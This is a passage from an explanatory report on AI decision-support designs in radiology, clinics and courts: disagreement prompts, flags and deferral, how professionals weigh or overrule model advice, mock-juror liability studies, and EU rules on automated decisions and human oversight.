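The change in the kind of mistake seems more likely to carry over. A radiologist who finds the German software's prompts annoying can avoid them by calling more exams suspicious. If she trusts the prompts to catch her misses, she may call more exams normal. Her overall accuracy could stay the same either way, so a hospital should track missed cancers and false alarms separately.

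### Measuring attention on unflagged cases

A hospital can first run the software without showing radiologists its flags, as in Penda's shadow mode, and measure what share of the unflagged cancers they find. It can then turn the flags on and check whether that share falls. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD came close to the first stage. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists read the exams without seeing the AI's results, and that exams with high AI scores went to a consensus discussion even if no radiologist had selected them. Staff, equipment and patients may change between the two stages, which would weaken the before-and-after comparison.

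Randomised display avoids this by switching the flags on and off at random over the same period. The useful comparison is between exams left unflagged when the flags are on and exams read with the flags off that would have been left unflagged. Radiologists must know when the flags are off, or they would take every exam to be clear. The simplest approach is to randomise whole sessions. MASAI's radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's exams they would read.

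Both methods need a very large number of exams, because unflagged cancers are rare. If a careful check of *n* cases finds no misses, a statistical rule of thumb puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the true miss rate at about 3 ÷ *n*. A hospital would therefore need to check about 3,000 unflagged exams without finding a miss to rule out a rate above one missed cancer per 1,000.

In the example, a radiologist who finds 80% of unflagged cancers misses about 0.25 cancers per 1,000 unflagged exams. If she finds only 40%, the point where flags stop helping, she misses 0.76 per 1,000. The table shows roughly how much data a hospital would need for an 80% chance of a clear answer.

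| Question | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Is she above the 40% threshold, if she really finds 80%? | 12,000 unflagged exams |
| Do flags lower the share she finds from 80% to 60%? | 93,000 unflagged exams with flags on, and as many with flags off |
| The same question, using planted cancers | about 80 planted cancers with flags on, and as many with flags off |

A radiologist who reads 5,000 exams a year would take about two and a half years to read 12,000 unflagged exams, followed by a wait for interval cancers to appear. Answering the second question would require a trial larger than MASAI, which had a calculated sample size of 100,000 women.

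Planted cases are far more efficient. The hospital adds old mammograms to the normal worklist, each with a known cancer that the software fails to flag, and counts how many of the cancers radiologists find. No patient is waiting for these results, and the hospital gets the answer immediately. But adding just one cancer per 1,000 unflagged exams nearly doubles the cancer rate among them, which may make radiologists more alert. A hospital might welcome that and keep planting cases permanently, but its results would not show how attentive radiologists are without planted cases. Staff would also need to know that the practice exists, and the software must remove each planted case before anyone contacts a patient about it.

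Audits start from cancers that were missed. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women who later developed interval cancers, and could see signs of cancer in 37 of them (31%). In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a similar review of 46 interval cancers, radiologists classified 17% as outright misses and another 22% as showing small but significant signs.

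The proportion of visible cancers matters because more attention would not have found the others. Reviewers who know that a woman developed cancer will see signs that an ordinary reader could reasonably overlook, so a hospital should mix in mammograms from healthy women and hide which are which. It should also record whether each missed cancer was flagged. In the Norwegian data, more than half of interval cancers fell below the top score, so many unflagged ones would be expected. A better warning sign would be a rise, after flagging begins, in the share of unflagged interval cancers that blinded reviewers can see.

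## When professionals overrule a prompt and when they give way

Suppose a radiologist is right on 90% of yes-or-no cases, the model is right on 92%, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 cases, both are right on 828 and both are wrong on 8. They disagree on the other 164. The model is right on 92 of these, or 56%, and she is right on the remaining 72.

She would be right on 900 cases if she never gave way, 920 if she always did, and 992 if she could always tell whether she or the prompt was right. Most of the possible gain from prompts therefore depends on telling good prompts from bad ones.

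### What changes the 56%

The model's share of the disagreements follows from the gap in accuracy and the number of disagreements:

model's share = 1/2 + (model's accuracy − professional's accuracy) ÷ (2 × share of cases on which they disagree)

Correlated errors reduce the number of disagreements. If the same films are hard for both her and the model, they might both be wrong on 50 cases instead of 8. They would then disagree on only 80, and the model would be right in 50 of those, or 62.5%. She would have more reason to trust each prompt, but prompts could catch fewer of her mistakes.

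The direction of the disagreement matters much more. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 films show a nodule, and each accuracy is the same for films with and without one.

| Disagreement | Cases | Model right |
|---|---|---|
| She says "normal", the model says "nodule" | 72 | 2 (2.5%) |
| She says "nodule", the model says "normal" | 92 | 90 (98%) |
| Both kinds | 164 | 92 (56%) |

A tool that prompts only after a "normal" report, like the German screening software, would be wrong 39 times in 40 at this threshold, so it needs a much higher one.

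Whether to give way also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a missed tumour is as bad as ten false alarms, a radiologist should give way whenever the chance of a tumour is above one in eleven, even if the prompt is probably wrong. German radiologists rejected about half of their prompts, and one prompt in eleven still led to a cancer diagnosis. By that weighting, if they had given way every time, the benefit of the cancers found would have roughly equalled the harm of the false alarms.

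She may also know something the model doesn't, including how sure she is. Suppose she is right on 99% of 750 clear films and 63% of 250 difficult ones, or 90% overall. If the model is right on 92% of both kinds, she should overrule it on the clear films and give way on the difficult ones, which would make her right on about 97% of all films. But difficult films are usually difficult for models too. If the model is right on 98% of the clear films and 74% of the difficult ones, it still averages 92%, but the same policy would make her right on only about 93%.

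People do rely on their confidence when deciding whether to accept an AI's answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles before and after seeing an AI's answer. Each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of adopting a conflicting answer by about 42%. But their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, averaging 3.7 out of 5 even though they got only 37% of the puzzles right. Adding an explanation to the AI's answer made them more confident but no more accurate.

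Professionals who overrule an algorithm are not always acting on useful information that it lacks. *Man and Machine* cites a study of sentencing in which the offender's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from the algorithm's advice. It also cites research in which some judges outperformed the algorithm.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets to estimate how well people choose when to give way. The datasets contain over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people, including dermatologists, doctors performing colonoscopies and many lay participants. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. So people can tell good advice from bad, but only slightly. At those rates, the radiologist in the first example would be right on 917 cases,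 3 fewer than if she always gave way.

### When refusing advice has a cost

A professional may also give way because overruling the advice feels risky. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a judge who can detain a defendant (the safe choice) or release him (the risky one). The judge uses the recommendation as a reference point for bad results, so a release that goes wrong is worse for the judge if the algorithm had recommended detention. This may be because the judge fears an audit or blame, or feels losses more keenly than gains.

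Suppose a needless detention and a mistaken release are equally bad for a judge, but a mistaken release is three times as bad if he was advised to detain. He would then release a defendant against that advice only if the risk were below 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25%, rather than the 50% threshold he would use without the added penalty.

In one example, the judge and the algorithm each have half of the evidence, a number between 0 and 1 with every value equally likely. The defendant will offend or fail to appear if the two numbers add up to at least 1. The algorithm recommends detention if its number is above 0.5. Suppose it recommends detention and the judge's number is 0.2. The defendant will then offend or fail to appear only if the algorithm's number is at least 0.8, which has a 40% chance. A judge who cared only about outcomes would release him, but the judge in this example detains him.

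| Errors per 1,000 defendants | No extra cost | Extra cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 250 | 250 |
| Algorithm always says "detain" or "release" | 125 | 141 |
| Algorithm gives no recommendation in the middle third | 83 | 90 |

Withholding the middle recommendations prevents 42 errors when the judge doesn't fear refusing a recommendation, and about 50 when the judge does. Most of the reduction occurs because a judge who sees no recommendation can infer that the algorithm's number is in the middle.

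The second example removes that advantage by showing the judge an exact probability, so hiding it can only remove information. The defendant's risk is the average of the two numbers. With the same extra penalty for refusing the advice, the judge detains everyone whose score is above 50%, whatever he has seen in court, and errors rise from 333 to 354 per 1,000. Hiding all scores between 40% and 60% brings them down to about 340. A score of 52% gives the judge little information about the defendant, but he still faces the full penalty for going against it, so he does better without it.

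A disagreement prompt fits this reasoning badly. It removes the recommendations that match the professional's decision, which are easy to follow, and keeps all those that are hard to refuse. But it may help that the prompt appears after she has made a decision. McLaughlin and Spiess cite experiments in which people followed recommendations less when they had first made a provisional judgment. The professional's own answer may then compete with the algorithm's as the default, though their theoretical model doesn't include this effect.

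### A rule for the worst case

A designer usually has records of unaided decisions and their outcomes, but doesn't know how people will respond to advice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, look for the rule that does best under the least favourable response. When both kinds of error are equally bad, the algorithm should recommend "yes" for a type of case if at least half of people's unaided "no" decisions were wrong, and "no" if at least half of their unaided "yes" decisions were wrong. If both conditions hold, it should give the recommendation with the larger guaranteed gain. If neither holds, it should give none.

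The proof needs assumptions about behaviour:

- A recommendation can move people only towards the recommended action.
- People follow advice at least as often when they would have been wrong as when they would have been right, and they follow it at least some of the time.
- When people receive no advice or ignore it, their decisions are on average at least as good as they would have been without the algorithm.

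The last assumption may fail in hospitals, because clinicians in Jabbour's experiment missed more treatments when the software withheld a prediction than when they had no AI. We can adjust the second assumption. If people are κ times as likely to follow advice when their first answer is wrong as when it is right, the cutoff for equally harmful errors becomes 1 ÷ (1 + κ). The rates from Berger and colleagues give κ = 34 ÷ 20 = 1.7, so a prompt would be worth showing when the first answer is at least 37% likely to be wrong. That figure is only illustrative, since κ probably varies between tasks and kinds of mistake.

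McLaughlin and Spiess also ran a hiring game with 1,083 online participants. Each participant knew which job an applicant wanted, while the algorithm knew only the applicant's personality type. Participants made the right decision 69.5% of the time without advice and 76.2% with an algorithm designed to be as accurate as possible on its own. Withholding its advice on two of the five personality types raised this to 78.8%. The highest score, 81.6%, came from an algorithm that advised on every applicant but left the engineers, whom participants could already judge well, out of the calculations behind its recommendations. When that algorithm also withheld some of its advice, the score was 80.1%, which was not significantly different. In this game, tailoring the advice to the applicants whom participants judged less well improved decisions more than withholding advice did.

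### Judging a model by its disagreements

With disagreement prompts, the professional sees no message when the model agrees with her. In the first example, the radiologist would see prompts on 164 cases and nothing on the other 836. The model is right on 99% of the cases without prompts but only 56% of those with them. If she judged the model by its prompts, she would think it was right only slightly more than half the time, although its overall accuracy is 92%.

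The correct figure for deciding whether to accept a prompt is 56%, and the 92% in a sales brochure would mislead her. A hospital should therefore tell staff how often past prompts in each direction were right, as well as the model's overall accuracy.

She can learn the 56% from experience only if somebody tells her which prompts were right. Otherwise she can judge the model only against her own opinion, which each prompt contradicts. Lu and Yin (2021) ran three randomised experiments on this problem in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*. When people had no information about a model's performance, they relied on it more if it agreed with them on cases they felt sure about. The effect changed once they learned the model's overall accuracy.

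Disagreement prompts never display that agreement, so a professional might come to trust the model too little. This is an inference, and some evidence points the other way. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had lay participants answer science and logic questions, then discuss five of them with a language model. Participants who learned the right answer after each discussion followed an always-right model 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, and the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive. Repeated bad advice without feedback did not make people less willing to follow the model, at least over five conversations. A short prompt may be easier to dismiss than a model that argues fluently.

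She could also read every prompt as a correction, and some clinicians do react to disagreement with doubt. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), clinicians thought aloud while choosing treatments with AI advice. Matching advice reassured some of them, but the advice more often raised doubts by conflicting with their first assessment. It never visibly influenced the decisions of seven others. The clinicians also saw advice that agreed with them, so the study can't show whether doubt would be stronger if every message were a disagreement. Seeing advice rarely may also make people more likely to give way, as in Noti and Chen's scarcity effect. Nobody appears to have measured whether professionals who see only disagreements more often overrule the advice or give way.

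### Losing false confirmation

Hiding agreement also has a benefit, because agreement is dangerous when the professional and the model are both wrong. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), 28 pathology professionals, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen.

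The researchers looked at cases where the professional's first estimate was wrong, and measured how strongly that estimate and the AI's advice each predicted the final answer. When the advice was within 15 percentage points of the first estimate and wrong in the same direction, the weights were 0.60 for the AI and 0.25 for the first estimate. When the advice was further away, they were 0.43 and 0.47. Pathologists seem to have relied on advice more when it repeated their mistake. However, the way the researchers selected cases could account for part of the gap. For close advice, they kept only cases in which the final answer also erred in that direction, but they applied no such filter to distant advice.

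Other studies that Rosbach and colleagues summarise fit the same pattern. Psychologists favoured AI output that matched their own judgment, and those who rated their expertise highly were more sceptical of output that didn't. Teachers were reluctant to accept predictions that conflicted with their beliefs about their students. In a study of recurring ear infections, almost no physician revised a wrong diagnosis after the AI confirmed it, and such cases made up two thirds of all errors.

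Part of the problem may be double counting. Amin and colleagues analyse people who treat the AI's recommendation as independent of what they already know, even when both rest on the same evidence. For example, a matching score from a model can feel to a radiologist like independent confirmation, even though she and the model looked at the same blurred film. In their analysis, when the overlap is moderate, advice from a weak AI makes such a person's decisions worse, so it is better to withhold it.

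A disagreement prompt doesn't show the professional a score when the model agrees with her. In the first example, she therefore sees no message in the 8 cases where both she and the model are wrong. She can still infer that the model agrees, but this probably reassures her less than seeing a matching score would. This is also a guess until somebody compares the two displays.

### Asking a second person

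A hospital can send the disagreement to someone else instead of asking the same radiologist to reconsider. Berger and colleagues studied one version of this, the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides.

If all errors are independent, and both people are right 90% of the time and the model 92%, this method is right on

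828 + (72 × 0.9) + (92 × 0.9) ≈ 976 cases in 1,000

It needs a second person for only 164 of them. Real errors are not independent. In the ten datasets, the second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right but rejected its advice in only 47% of the cases where it was wrong, presumably because some cases are hard for both people and AI. People who reconsidered their own answers rejected wrong advice 80% of the time, but mostly because they rejected nearly all advice.

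| When the person and the AI disagree | Same person reconsiders | Second person decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (21% of all cases) | 34% follow the AI | 71% side with the AI |
| AI wrong (13% of all cases) | 80% reject the AI's answer | 47% reject the AI's answer |

The second person did better overall because the AI was right in most disagreements. Accuracy was 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points higher than with ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets. But by the averages in the table, the second person settled about 21 of every 34 disagreements correctly, the same number as always siding with the AI would have. The extra person may add little accuracy where the law allows a model to decide, but when a human must decide, the method gets people to accept good advice without having to persuade them.

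People of every skill level did better with a strong or average tiebreaker than with AI advice, but worse with a weak one. Berger and colleagues suggest having senior staff break ties, so that they would see only disputed cases. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) compared the same method with a human-only majority vote in six datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and predictions of rearrest. The method was more accurate in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 points.

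Both papers paired answers that people had already given. In a working hospital, a second radiologist who receives only disputed films knows that they are disputed, which might make her more careful or more inclined to find something. Staff time is another limit, since 22% to 49% of cases in the ten datasets needed a tiebreaker. A programme like the German one would need much less of it, because fewer than 1% of exams in the AI group produced a prompt. A colleague who can't see the first report or the score could review that programme's rejected prompts, which would test decisions that usually go unchecked.

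Software could also combine the two judgments itself. If the radiologist is 99% sure that a film is normal and the model gives a 92% chance of a nodule, multiplying the odds leaves about a 90% chance that the film is normal, provided the evidence is independent, both numbers are well calibrated and neither already reflects how common nodules are. In a further study, which used visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues tried a cruder rule that took the AI's answer when the AI was confident and otherwise kept the participant's. The rule was right on 69.5% of puzzles, compared with 60.5% for the participants, who could see the AI's probabilities. The researchers worked out the rule afterwards on the same data, so it might do less well on new puzzles.

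Professionals need time to reconsider their judgment. *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who had 25 seconds disagreed with wrong AI predictions more often than people who had 10. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), faulty advice overturned initially correct assessments in pathology about 7% of the time, and reliance on the AI increased under time pressure. Professionals may therefore consider a prompt least carefully when their clinic is running late.

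### Requiring a reason for overruling

Some hospitals and courts may want professionals to write down why they overruled the algorithm. This might act like the fixed penalty in an extension of the model in McLaughlin and Spiess's first paper, which applies to any departure from the recommendation, whether or not it turns out to be a mistake. If writing a reason amounts to a penalty of 0.2 for the judge, on the same scale as before, he releases a defendant against advice only when the risk is below 40%, instead of 50%. If the penalty is more than 1, he detains everyone the algorithm recommends detaining, including people he is certain are safe.

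Requiring a little extra effort to overrule a prompt mostly discourages overruling in close cases, where giving way does little harm. But typing a reason takes the same effort however much harm giving way would do to the patient. On a busy afternoon, a radiologist might accept a prompt she believes is wrong because she can recall the patient with one click, while typing a reason takes a minute.

Writing a reason could also improve the decision by making the professional look at the film again, and it leaves a record. In Kenya, clinicians fully followed only a fifth of red alerts, and the panel that judged those alerts often could not know why a clinician had declined. A written reason such as "patient can't afford the test" would have let the panel tell sensible refusals from careless ones.

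Direct measurements of these effects are hard to find. A hospital could get them by requiring a reason for refusals on a random half of prompts and having reviewers judge the final decisions without knowing which half each case came from. It should count good and bad refusals separately, because a lower overrule rate could mean either better judgment or less willingness to object. For a third group of prompts, the hospital could require professionals to give a reason whether they keep or change their answer, which would preserve the pause for thought without making it easier to give way than to refuse.

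## Which decisions professionals regard as their own

When a radiologist has to explain in writing why she overruled a prompt, she answers for that decision more openly than for one where she followed the model, although she signs both reports. It is less clear whether she regards both decisions as her own, partly because "her own" can mean several things.

### Authority, causation, responsibility and blame

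Formal authority is the right to make a decision and the duty to sign for it. Laws, contracts and hospital policies usually specify who has it, so a researcher can look it up.

Causal contribution is how much a result depended on what a person or software did. Researchers can estimate it by randomly showing advice on some cases and hiding it on others, then comparing the decisions. Disagreement prompts make this easier because the software records the professional's answer before and after each prompt.

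Felt responsibility is the closest of the four to decision ownership, and researchers usually measure it by asking people about it. *Give Me a Choice* (2024), a study of AI support that restricts people's options, has separate questionnaire items for responsibility, causation, control and blame after a drone crash. The items include "I caused the drone to crash" and "I could have prevented the drone from crashing". A person could reject the first and still agree with the second.

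To measure how others assign blame, researchers describe a mistake to people and ask them who was responsible, or whether an injured patient should win in court. Real verdicts would be better evidence. But most malpractice claims end in private settlements and the rest can take years, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

A decision can belong to different people depending on which of the four measures is used. UK rules require a human to sign X-ray reports, so if software drafts a normal report and a radiologist signs it after a two-second glance, she has all the formal authority but has contributed almost nothing to the decision.

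### Who owns a case under each design

| Case | Formal authority | What the model contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral: the model reports the film alone | The hospital, unless the law requires a person to sign | The whole decision |
| Deferral: the model hands the film over | The radiologist | The choice of film, but no advice |
| Abstention: she misses a disease whose score the software withheld | The radiologist | Possibly a push towards "no" |
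| Flag: she misses a tumour on an unflagged film | The radiologist | Possibly less attention to the film |
| Disagreement prompt: she changes her report | The radiologist | The reason for the change |

When the model reports a film without anyone looking at it, the people who chose the cutoff have already determined roughly how many diseased films it will pass as normal. If a patient whose diseased film was passed this way later falls ill, the decision belongs more to those people than to any radiologist.

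When the model defers a film to a radiologist, the reading is entirely hers, but the model still affects her work by determining which films she reads. If she misses a tumour on the fortieth difficult film of the afternoon, she made that decision under a workload that she didn't choose and that made a mistake likely.

Responsibility is hardest to assign when a radiologist misses a cancer that the software did not flag. Suppose that a radiologist would find 80 of 100 unflagged cancers without the software, but finds 60 when she knows that other films carry flags. She misses 40 instead of 20, so the flags caused at least 20 of the 40 misses. If her sensitivity instead fell by the 32 points that Chen's team measured in English readers, the flags would account for at least 32 of 52 misses. But nobody can tell which misses the flags caused, because each patient's file contains only a normal report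 with the radiologist's name on it.

The model's influence is easiest to prove when a prompt leads a radiologist to change her report. The log then shows "no abnormality", the prompt, and "nodule", in that order, and she would almost certainly have left the report as it was without the prompt. The model's influence is hardest to prove when the absence of a flag made her careless. A hospital that judges the software by its logs will therefore tend to credit it with the cancers it helped her find and blame her for the ones it helped her miss.

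### People who receive their work from an AI

No study appears to have compared how responsible professionals feel for their decisions under these designs. The closest experiments measured how well people performed and how they felt about their work when an AI chose that work for them.

For *Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues recruited 196 people through Prolific and asked each to sort 20 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bears and boats. Their model handed over the photographs on which it predicted a person would do better. Two groups received these photographs. The first group read that the AI would decide which images to pass on, and saw five images that it had already labelled. The second group was not told about the AI's role. A control group received photographs chosen at random from the whole set.

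| | Told about the delegation | Not told | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.5% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.62 | 3.35 |
| Self-efficacy (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 5.37 | 4.63 |

Self-efficacy is a person's confidence that she can do the task. The model would have been right on only 60% of the photographs it handed over. The person and model together reached 80.0% accuracy, compared with 75.8% for the model alone.

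Knowing about the delegation made no detectable difference to any of the three measures. People did better and felt better because they received photographs that suited them. Hemmer and colleagues conclude that higher self-efficacy drove both improvements. In their analysis, it accounts for most of the gain in satisfaction (0.29 of 0.34 points), but for only about 0.5 of the 3.4 extra photographs that people got right. They measured self-efficacy after the task, so people may have felt confident because they had found the photographs easy.

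The result depends on what triggers the handover. This model handed over the cases people were good at, whereas a confidence band hands over the cases the model is uncertain about. In Bondi's Serengeti experiment, people were right on only 58% of such pictures when they saw no message. A radiologist who reads only blurred and ambiguous films might well end the day less satisfied and less sure of her skill.

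Hemmer and colleagues did not ask participants whether they felt responsible for their answers. They cite management research in which employees felt more responsible for results when a supervisor delegated work to them, but those supervisors were human. Being good at a task is also different from regarding the decision as one's own, since a radiologist could feel fully capable of reading the films on her list and still think of the list as the software's.

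Researchers could add the missing questions to an existing design without much difficulty. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), a study of workers' concerns about how others see them, people categorised 50 pictures, choosing an answer before they saw the AI's recommendation. If the two matched, the software told them so and went to the next picture. This is close to prompting people only when the AI disagrees, except that they also learn when it agrees. Researchers could ask how responsible people felt for answers they kept, answers they changed and answers they never had to reconsider, then repeat the questions with deferral and flags.

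Testimony from professionals is just as scarce. Vyonne Njeri, the Kenyan clinical officer whose yellow alert led her to a baby's heart murmur, told NPR that she would have missed it "on any other day". She finds the tool's recommendations helpful about half the time and says that the others are seldom wrong. She credits the software with the prompt, although she listened to the baby's heart, recognised the sound and referred him herself. She may regard the diagnosis as shared. One clinician's account can't show how common that view is, and there seems to be no interview or survey evidence on this question from judges or caseworkers who use selective tools.

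### Responsibility when a person works beside an AI

Studies of people who work with an AI on every case offer some hints, but applying them to selective advice is extrapolation. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found that people held the human responsible rather than the machine.

In four studies, with about 300 to 600 people in each, participants read about a bank's lending team in which a human worked with either an AI or another human. The team made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and nothing in the story indicated which member had caused it. Participants then rated the human's responsibility from 0 to 100. Across the studies, ratings were 7 to 14 points higher when the other team member was an AI. In the last study, some people imagined themselves in the job and others judged somebody else.

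| Whose responsibility | With an AI teammate | With a human teammate |
|---|---|---|
| One's own | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| Another employee's | 64.1 | 55.1 |

Nyilasy and colleagues describe the effect as strong enough to counteract the self-serving bias, people's tendency to shift blame away from themselves. With either kind of teammate, people still rated themselves 8 to 10 points lower than they rated others. But working with an AI raised their self-ratings by about as much as the bias lowered them.

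Perceived autonomy best fits the results. Participants saw the AI as less free to choose than a person would be, so they held the human responsible for the judgment. The studies did not support two other explanations, that the AI threatened people's self-worth or that people thought it lacked a mind. The researchers did not preregister the studies, and participants had nothing at stake when they rated an imagined mistake, whereas a loan officer could lose her job over a real one.

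If feeling responsible depends on autonomy, professionals using selective tools should feel most responsible for deferred films and unflagged misses, where the software gave no instruction, and least responsible for films that the model reported alone. Reports they changed after a prompt should fall in between, depending on whether the prompt felt like a suggestion or an order. Nobody has tested this. The stories also did not specify what caused the mistake, whereas the log of a disagreement prompt often shows the cause.

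### What mock jurors decided

The evidence is better on how other people blame professionals. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 members of the public hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist. In one case the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly varied whether an AI had been involved, whether it had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned how often it made mistakes. The results for the brain bleed follow.

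| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned its error rate | 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The error rate in the third row was the false omission rate, the share of the AI's all-clears that are wrong.

In the second row, the radiologist missed an abnormality that the AI had not flagged either. Participants were slightly more lenient than when there was no AI, but chance could easily produce a 6-point gap in a study of this size. In the last row, the radiologist overruled a correct flag, and the AI clearly hurt the defence. Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI gets everything right, and that learning its error rate makes them more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it.

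In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026), the team then tested whether the order of work matters, in an experiment with 282 people. In both versions, the AI correctly flagged bleeding on a brain scan, the radiologist reported none, and the patient received a drug that made the bleed disastrous. The radiologist either read the scan once, after seeing the flag, or read it first without AI and then again with the AI's result.

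Of the 142 people told that the radiologist read the images once, 106 (75%) decided that she had failed in her duty of care. Of the 140 told that she read them twice, 74 (53%) decided the same. The lower figure is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment for a radiologist who had no AI, so reading the images before seeing the AI's output may remove most of the penalty for overruling a correct flag.

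It is unclear why participants blamed the radiologist less when she read the scan before seeing the AI's result. She also looked at the scan twice, so they may have rewarded her for extra effort rather than for forming her own opinion. A study could test this by describing a radiologist who looked twice with the AI's flag on the screen both times. A disagreement prompt might protect a radiologist from blame less if she dismissed it with one click and never reopened the images. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether two readings would also reduce blame when the AI misses the abnormality too.

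These participants were all lay people judging a short written case, without lawyers, expert witnesses or other jurors. Most European countries don't use juries in malpractice cases, so the results are more relevant to the United States.

### Why a logged disagreement feels risky

Courts see a professional's decision to overrule software only when it ended badly. Suppose a radiologist dismisses a prompt about a shadow behind a 58-year-old man's collarbone. If the shadow is a rib, she has spared him a scan, but nobody will check the log to give her credit. If it is a tumour, his lawyer may obtain a record showing that the software flagged the right spot and she rejected the warning.

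Following a wrong prompt carries less risk for the radiologist, because the result is an unnecessary scan and she can point to the warning. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports that an earlier experiment by Tobia and colleagues found potential jurors surprisingly favourable to the use of AI in medicine. The radiologist also cannot expect the manufacturer to share the blame. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, an older article on the UK and Ireland, reports that courts had seemed reluctant to hold developers liable.

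Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because the consequences for them are too severe if they are wrong. As a result, patients go through extra tests and anxiety.

The jurors' verdicts give a rough idea of how far this might shift her decisions. If she still counts a missed tumour as ten false alarms, her cutoff for accepting a prompt is a 9% chance of a tumour. Jurors were about 1.3 times as likely to find against a radiologist who missed a tumour after dismissing a prompt as against one who missed it without AI (75% against 56%). If she therefore weighs misses after a prompt 1.3 times as heavily, her cutoff falls to about 7%, and she recalls a few patients who would have been better off without the tests. This shift is small, but it would be larger if she fears a lawsuit much more than the odds justify,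 as she may.

### Does deciding first keep the decision hers?

One argument for disagreement prompts is that the decision remains the professional's own. The radiologist has read the film and reached a judgment before the software can influence her, so the prompt works like a second opinion. The juror experiment supports this argument, but only with respect to blame. Professionals also don't treat the prompts as binding. German radiologists often rejected theirs, and Kenyan clinicians often followed only part of the advice.

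Critics can reply that the log matters more than the moment of decision, because a system that prompts only on disagreement records each time a professional went against the model. German radiologists rejected 1,156 prompts over 20 months, about ten each, and each rejection could become evidence in a complaint. If managers also rank clinicians by unresolved alerts, as Penda did, or require reasons only for refusals, the easiest way to keep a clean record is to accept the model's advice. Professionals would still enter the first answer themselves, but they would increasingly choose their final answer to avoid an entry in the log.

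The two arguments are compatible, because one is about how she forms her opinion and the other is about what happens to her if she keeps it. The evidence suggests that prompts alone don't produce compliance. At Penda, clinicians resolved more of their red alerts only after the software became faster and managers added coaching and rankings. The organisation's use of its records is therefore at least as plausible a cause of compliance as the prompt.

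A hospital could test whether logging rejected prompts worsens radiologists' judgment by telling a random half of them that managers will review their rejections, then showing both groups planted films with prompts known to be wrong. If the radiologists under review accept more of the wrong prompts, the log is making their judgment worse. The hospital could also record when radiologists were right to reject a prompt.

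A professional who feels strongly that a decision is hers may also defend it when she ought to change it. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who had already given a wrong answer usually kept it even when the AI was right.

### European law

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, with stricter conditions for health data.

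This rule can still apply when a person signs off on the decision. In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered a German credit agency that calculated scores automatically and passed them to lenders. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it when deciding whether to grant a loan.

Deferral is the design most likely to fall under Article 22, because the model decides some cases alone. By the reasoning in SCHUFA, having an official sign those decisions without examining them might not take them outside it. A disagreement prompt is probably the safest design, since the professional reaches an answer before the score can influence her. A decision she changes after a prompt is less clearly safe, especially if staff almost always switch to the model's answer.

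The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would replace a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to have dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its position on the package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported that negotiations with the other EU institutions would follow. The existing Article 22 applies in the meantime.

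Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay alert to automation bias and can disregard or reverse an output. These duties do not apply yet because an amendment adopted in the summer of 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Systems used in areas such as the courts and essential services now have until 2 December 2027, and those built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. Medical devices are in the later group, according to the National Law Review.

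Once Article 14 applies, a radiologist must be able to overrule the software. The article does not settle who is liable if she overrules it and is wrong.
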